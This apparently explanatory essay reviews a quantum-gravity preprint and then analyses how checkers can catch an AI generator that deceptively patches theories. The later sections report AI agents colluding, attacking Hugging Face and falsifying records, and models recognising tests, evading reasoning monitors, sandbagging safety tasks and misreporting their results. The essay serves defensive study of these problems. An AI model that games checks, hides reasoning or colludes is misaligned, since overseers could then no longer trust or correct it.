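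The third result is a correction proportional to the logarithm of the area, which the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated for large black holes by a different method. Chandrasekaran reports the same coefficient for a black hole of fixed mass. This check is more demanding because the coefficient doesn't follow from the value of G alone. But the coefficient depends only on massless particles and the shape of the black hole, and the only massless particle in this theory is the graviton. Any theory that reduces to general relativity with gravitons at low energies should therefore give the same number. Sen's answer was public, so this was not a withheld check.

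All three results follow from established physics once a theory contains general relativity and treats its small ripples as quantum particles, so they give much less support than three independent results would. Failure to reproduce any of them would have been serious, but many theories that differ at high energies could reproduce all three.

### Where the finite answers come from

The new claims concern conditions where standard calculations give infinities. Chandrasekaran argues that the sums over intermediate states are always finite, even when they include gravitons of arbitrarily short wavelength. His proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that if time evolution is unitary, meaning total probability is always 1, the sum can't exceed the product of the lengths of the initial and final state vectors.

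This inequality holds in every quantum theory with unitary evolution, so the finiteness depends on whether the evolution is unitary. Chandrasekaran makes it unitary by definition, building the algebra of observables from unitary operators, one for each allowed change to the action, and identifying time evolution with one of them. The finiteness is therefore close to an assumption. A proof would have to show that the Hamiltonian, the energy operator of quantum gravity, generates such an evolution. Infinities in quantum field theory often appear at this stage, when physicists try to define products of fields at the same point.

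The paper does give a Hamiltonian. It comes from the classical action, and a standard rule for ordering products turns it into an operator. But the paper's main worked example of a finite amplitude doesn't use it to evolve the state. In the example, one operation creates a pair of gravitons on a light cone and a second one destroys the pair. The result is

(1/2s²) Σ e^(−2ik/s)/k²

where s = A/(4Għ) and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with larger k for shorter wavelengths. The sum is finite because of the 1/k², which comes from the widths chosen for the Gaussian state. Expanding the exponential in powers of G before summing produces a term with Σ 1/k, which is infinite.

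Chandrasekaran also chose the exponential factor by deciding how the second operation shifts each wave. If that factor did not depend on G, the expansion would contain no infinity to remove. He gives physical reasons for both choices. The widths follow the usual scaling for a single graviton, and the shift is of the same order of magnitude as the delay one graviton causes in light rays travelling to the corner. Still, the example only illustrates how expanding too early can produce an infinity, and doesn't show that the infinities of general relativity arise this way.

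He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent states. If it had infinitely many, a huge number of them would have almost the same corner area. A boost would then affect them all almost identically and leave the correlation between gravitational waves on the two sides of the corner nearly unchanged. But in a smooth spacetime, a boost to 76% of the speed of light reduces that correlation by about 21%. He calculates this reduction by expanding around a smooth solution of Einstein's equations, so this argument also relies on the established theory.

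### What critics have said

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the paper doesn't come close to formulating a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports his post and adds that Claude identified more than ten problems when he had it review the paper. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. That is a reason to check his objections, but not to dismiss them.

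The most specific objections appear in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, which attributes them to a critic who reviewed the paper separately. The critic argues that finite amplitudes are not yet a full quantum theory of gravity. The finiteness proof is general, which supports this objection.

The critic also objects that the paper takes as an axiom a basic symmetry of general relativity, which requires the laws of physics to be the same in all coordinates. The critic says the paper doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all the axioms. The paper partly supports these objections, since Chandrasekaran uses the symmetry as a premise when he argues that the number of states is finite. But he also says an appendix shows that his formulation of gravity satisfies the axioms, so reviewers need to decide whether that argument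 works.

A third objection is that solving the classical equations first may not lead to a unique quantum theory. Chandrasekaran leaves a related question open. He has to extend the Gaussian state to the full set of observables to compare states with different corner areas, and he picks one extension without establishing whether others would give an equivalent theory. Until someone settles this, a checker should count the extension as a free choice.

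Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the paper without addressing its equations. According to Rzeczpospolita, he said that he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had held up. That is a reason to doubt the paper at first, but it doesn't identify an error in it. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive, calling the paper an interesting project containing work that would once have taken years. He thought that before AI it would have attracted less attention and less fierce criticism. Rzeczpospolita quotes no reply from Chandrasekaran to any of the critics.

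The preprint had not passed peer review when these reports appeared. Reviewers need to look especially closely at how Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of limited size contains any states at all. He estimates a probability by treating quantum operators that don't commute as if they were ordinary numbers. He calls this step heuristic in a footnote and describes the result as "strong evidence" rather than a proof. The later arguments about the number of states and the entropy build on it. Reviewers also need to check the calculation of Sen's coefficient and the derivation of Einstein's equations.

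A more informative test would be to calculate how two gravitons scatter off each other. In the standard approach, this calculation produces an infinity at the second level of quantum corrections, and removing it introduces a constant whose value general relativity doesn't determine. A complete quantum theory of gravity should determine that value. If Chandrasekaran's theory gave a value that didn't depend on the choice of Gaussian widths or the extension, it would make a prediction that general relativity doesn't.

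## When the generator is trying to deceive the checker

Training alone can produce patches, but a deceptive generator also fits them to the tests it expects. Some countermeasures then fail, while others still work even if the generator knows exactly how they operate.

### When patching pays

Suppose a generator earns 1 if the checker accepts its theory and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt succeeds with probability h. The checker catches a patched theory with probability d, and the generator then earns nothing. Patching earns 1 − d on average, so it pays whenever

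1 − d > h

To make honesty the better choice, the checker has to catch more than 20% of patches on an easy problem where h is 0.8, but more than 95% on a hard one where h is 0.05. The hardest problems, where a new theory would be most useful, therefore need the most reliable checks.

A penalty makes the checker's task easier. If getting caught costs the generator F, patching earns 1 − d − dF, and the required detection rate falls to (1 − h)/(1 + F). But an honest theory can also be wrong, and the checker may mistake it for a patched one. If the checker penalises a share q of honest failures, an honest attempt earns only h − (1 − h)qF, and the required detection rate becomes

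(1 − h)(1 + qF)/(1 + F)

The table gives the results for h = 0.05.

| Penalty F | Detection needed, no honest failures penalised | Detection needed, 10% of honest failures penalised | Average reward for honesty in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 67% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 52% | −0.045 |
| 4 | 19% | 27% | −0.33 |
| 9 | 9.5% | 18% | −0.81 |

If the checker penalises every failed theory alike, q is 100% and the required rate is 95% again, however large the penalty. Even when q is 10%, a penalty of more than about half the reward makes an honest attempt worth less than submitting nothing, so an honest generator would avoid hard problems.

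The checker should therefore penalise only concealment that it can prove, such as a write-up that doesn't match the submitted code. It can also give a small reward for admitting failure. If reporting "no theory worked" earns 0.3, an honest generator earns 0.335 on average, and the required detection rate falls from 95% to 66.5% even with no penalty. But a generator can then collect the 0.3 without trying.

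A generator acts on its own estimate of d, which may be wrong, and the checker doesn't have the true value either. A checker that caught 95% of the patches from earlier generators may catch a smaller share from a deceptive one, because a deceptive generator will choose the patch it estimates is least likely to be caught.

### Which countermeasures still work

Hiding the limits gives little protection in a mature field, because the generator can guess them.

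Random probes still work if the checker draws them after the generator has committed to a theory. This holds even if the generator knows the range, distribution and number of probes, provided it can't read or influence the source of the random numbers. Its best response is to keep the defect small. With 300 probes, the chance of catching a defect is 95% if it covers 1% of the sampled conditions, but 26% if it covers 0.1%. Probes therefore limit how large a defect the generator can expect to hide, but only where the checker has reference values.

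An AI model that answers questions about its theory can react to being tested, unlike a written formula. The checker should therefore accept only a fixed formula, or a program whose only input is the physical conditions, and run it where the generator can't intervene.

A smooth patch can pass a description-length test, and a generator that knows which language the test uses can search for a patch that is short in that language. The checker should therefore keep the language secret until the generator has committed to a theory.

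Derivations leave a deceptive generator more freedom, because it can find the formula and then write natural-looking assumptions that lead to it. The checker can still use the assumption trace to catch a premise that serves only one limit. The trace can't show that the generator chose a broader premise for honest reasons, but the checker can test what that premise implies in other cases.

Researchers would find it harder to confirm that a deceptive model doesn't know the limits, because they usually test for missing knowledge by asking the model questions, and it could pretend not to know the answers.

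Behavioural tests alone can't rule out a defect that appears only in rare conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in tests of AI models, because nobody can test a model in every possible situation and some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use.

### Evidence that models reason about tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness doesn't have to appear in what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that each one's internal activity could be used to partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones.

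In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness affected how often it misbehaved. In a follow-up published by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the remarks to part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The frequency of the remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment tests.

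Limit checks are more like tests of ability than alignment tests, and in tests of ability the model never said that it was in an alignment test. But its broader habit of reasoning about how someone might score or monitor its work increased in both kinds of test. For example, when o3 faced an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents acted on such reasoning. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research.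 Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. For them h was zero, so any chance of passing made cheating worthwhile. They had already found a way to produce the right strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore tried to falsify the records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. A generator that has the right limit but no honest derivation is in a similar position. If the checker plans to inspect how the generator reached its theory, a system outside the generator's control has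 to keep the record.

The checker could also read the generator's written reasoning for signs of a patch, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that the next version evaded monitoring better in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

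Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying the task measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also reported numbers for some of its solutions that differed from those in its code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

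A model can also misjudge what a test measures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. All six respected them less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models respected the warning in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed the test's purpose, and in 23% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A generator that wrongly guesses what a checker is testing could likewise spoil a theory it would otherwise have got right.

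Checkers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that tests based on real conversations triggered evaluation awareness about as often as real use did. For theories, checkers would audit routine submissions without announcing which ones.

The closest evidence from research work is OpenAI's tests of Astra on programming tasks, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when OpenAI presented the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in real sessions, where Astra's written reasoning mostly contained no obvious decision to do worse. They have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic,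 and one suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

None of these studies asked a model to propose a scientific theory. They show that models can reason about scoring and hide things when told to, but not that any model has knowingly presented a false theory as sound, or how often one would.

### Restricting the language of the theory

The checker can limit what a generator can hide by restricting the language in which theories are written. Banning conditionals and absolute values rules out the conditional radiation law and leaves arithmetic, powers, exponentials and logarithms. Two formulas built from these can't be identical over part of a range and different over the rest, as long as no denominator, and nothing inside a root or logarithm, reaches zero within that range.

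A patch therefore has to depart slightly from the established formula even inside the regime. But this departure may be too small to detect, and the checker can't tell it from a true theory's departure without knowing the correct first correction to the formula.

A small language also reduces the number of theories that the generator can choose from. Without "less than" and "if–then–else", the language used earlier for the radiation laws has ten symbols, so it contains at most 10¹¹ formulas of up to 11 symbols. If a wrong formula fails over at least a share p of the conditions, the chance that any wrong formula in the language passes N random probes is at most

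10¹¹ × (1 − p)^N

For p = 1%, keeping this below 5% takes about 2,800 probes instead of 300. Each adjustable three-digit constant adds about 700. In return, the guarantee holds even if the generator had access to all the probes before writing the theory, because it covers every formula the generator could have produced. The drawback is that the true theory may be too long for the language or need an operation that the checker has banned.

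### Having a different model derive the limit again

A second model can test a derivation by working out the result independently. The checker gives the second model the theory's assumptions and the quantity to calculate, but not the original derivation or the expected answer. If the second model can't reach the known limit without adding an assumption, the first derivation may have hidden one.

The second model may remember a famous limit instead of deriving it, just as models in invented worlds fell back on real physics. An altered assumption can expose this. Suppose the checker changes Planck's assumption so that a light wave can hold at most one energy step of size hν, instead of any whole number. The radiation law then becomes

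x³/(e^x + 1)

The altered theory still approaches Wien's law at high frequencies, but at low frequencies it approaches x³/2 instead of x². If the second model gives x² as the low-frequency limit, it has probably recalled the Rayleigh–Jeans law, and its agreement about the original theory is weak evidence.

The checker also has to prevent the two models from communicating. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face incident from one another, but agents running on at least two different models cooperated. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' general tendency to help their peers.

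### Errors that AI systems share

Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this was more common between more accurate models. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

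Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. If even one derivation differs from the rest, a checker should therefore examine the disputed step instead of accepting the majority's answer.

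Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to measure reliably how often their wrong answers overlap.

All these studies used questions with a few fixed answers, so two wrong models are more likely to agree by chance. A derivation can go wrong in many more ways, which makes two models less likely to reach the same wrong formula by accident. But they can still have learned the same misconception from textbooks, or both adjust a sign to get the limit they expect.

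Shared errors can undo the benefit of a second checker. Suppose two AI checkers each catch 80% of patched theories. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, just above the 95% needed when h is 0.05. If the second checker instead misses 60% of the patches that the first one missed, together they catch only 88%, and patching is again worthwhile for the generator.

The checker can try to choose models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs two models several times on the same questions and compares every pairing of their answers. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, its score is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A checker could calculate this score for pairs of candidate models on derivations with known errors and choose a pair with a low score. But the score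 may not carry over to a new theory, and a deceptive generator could look for errors that both models miss.
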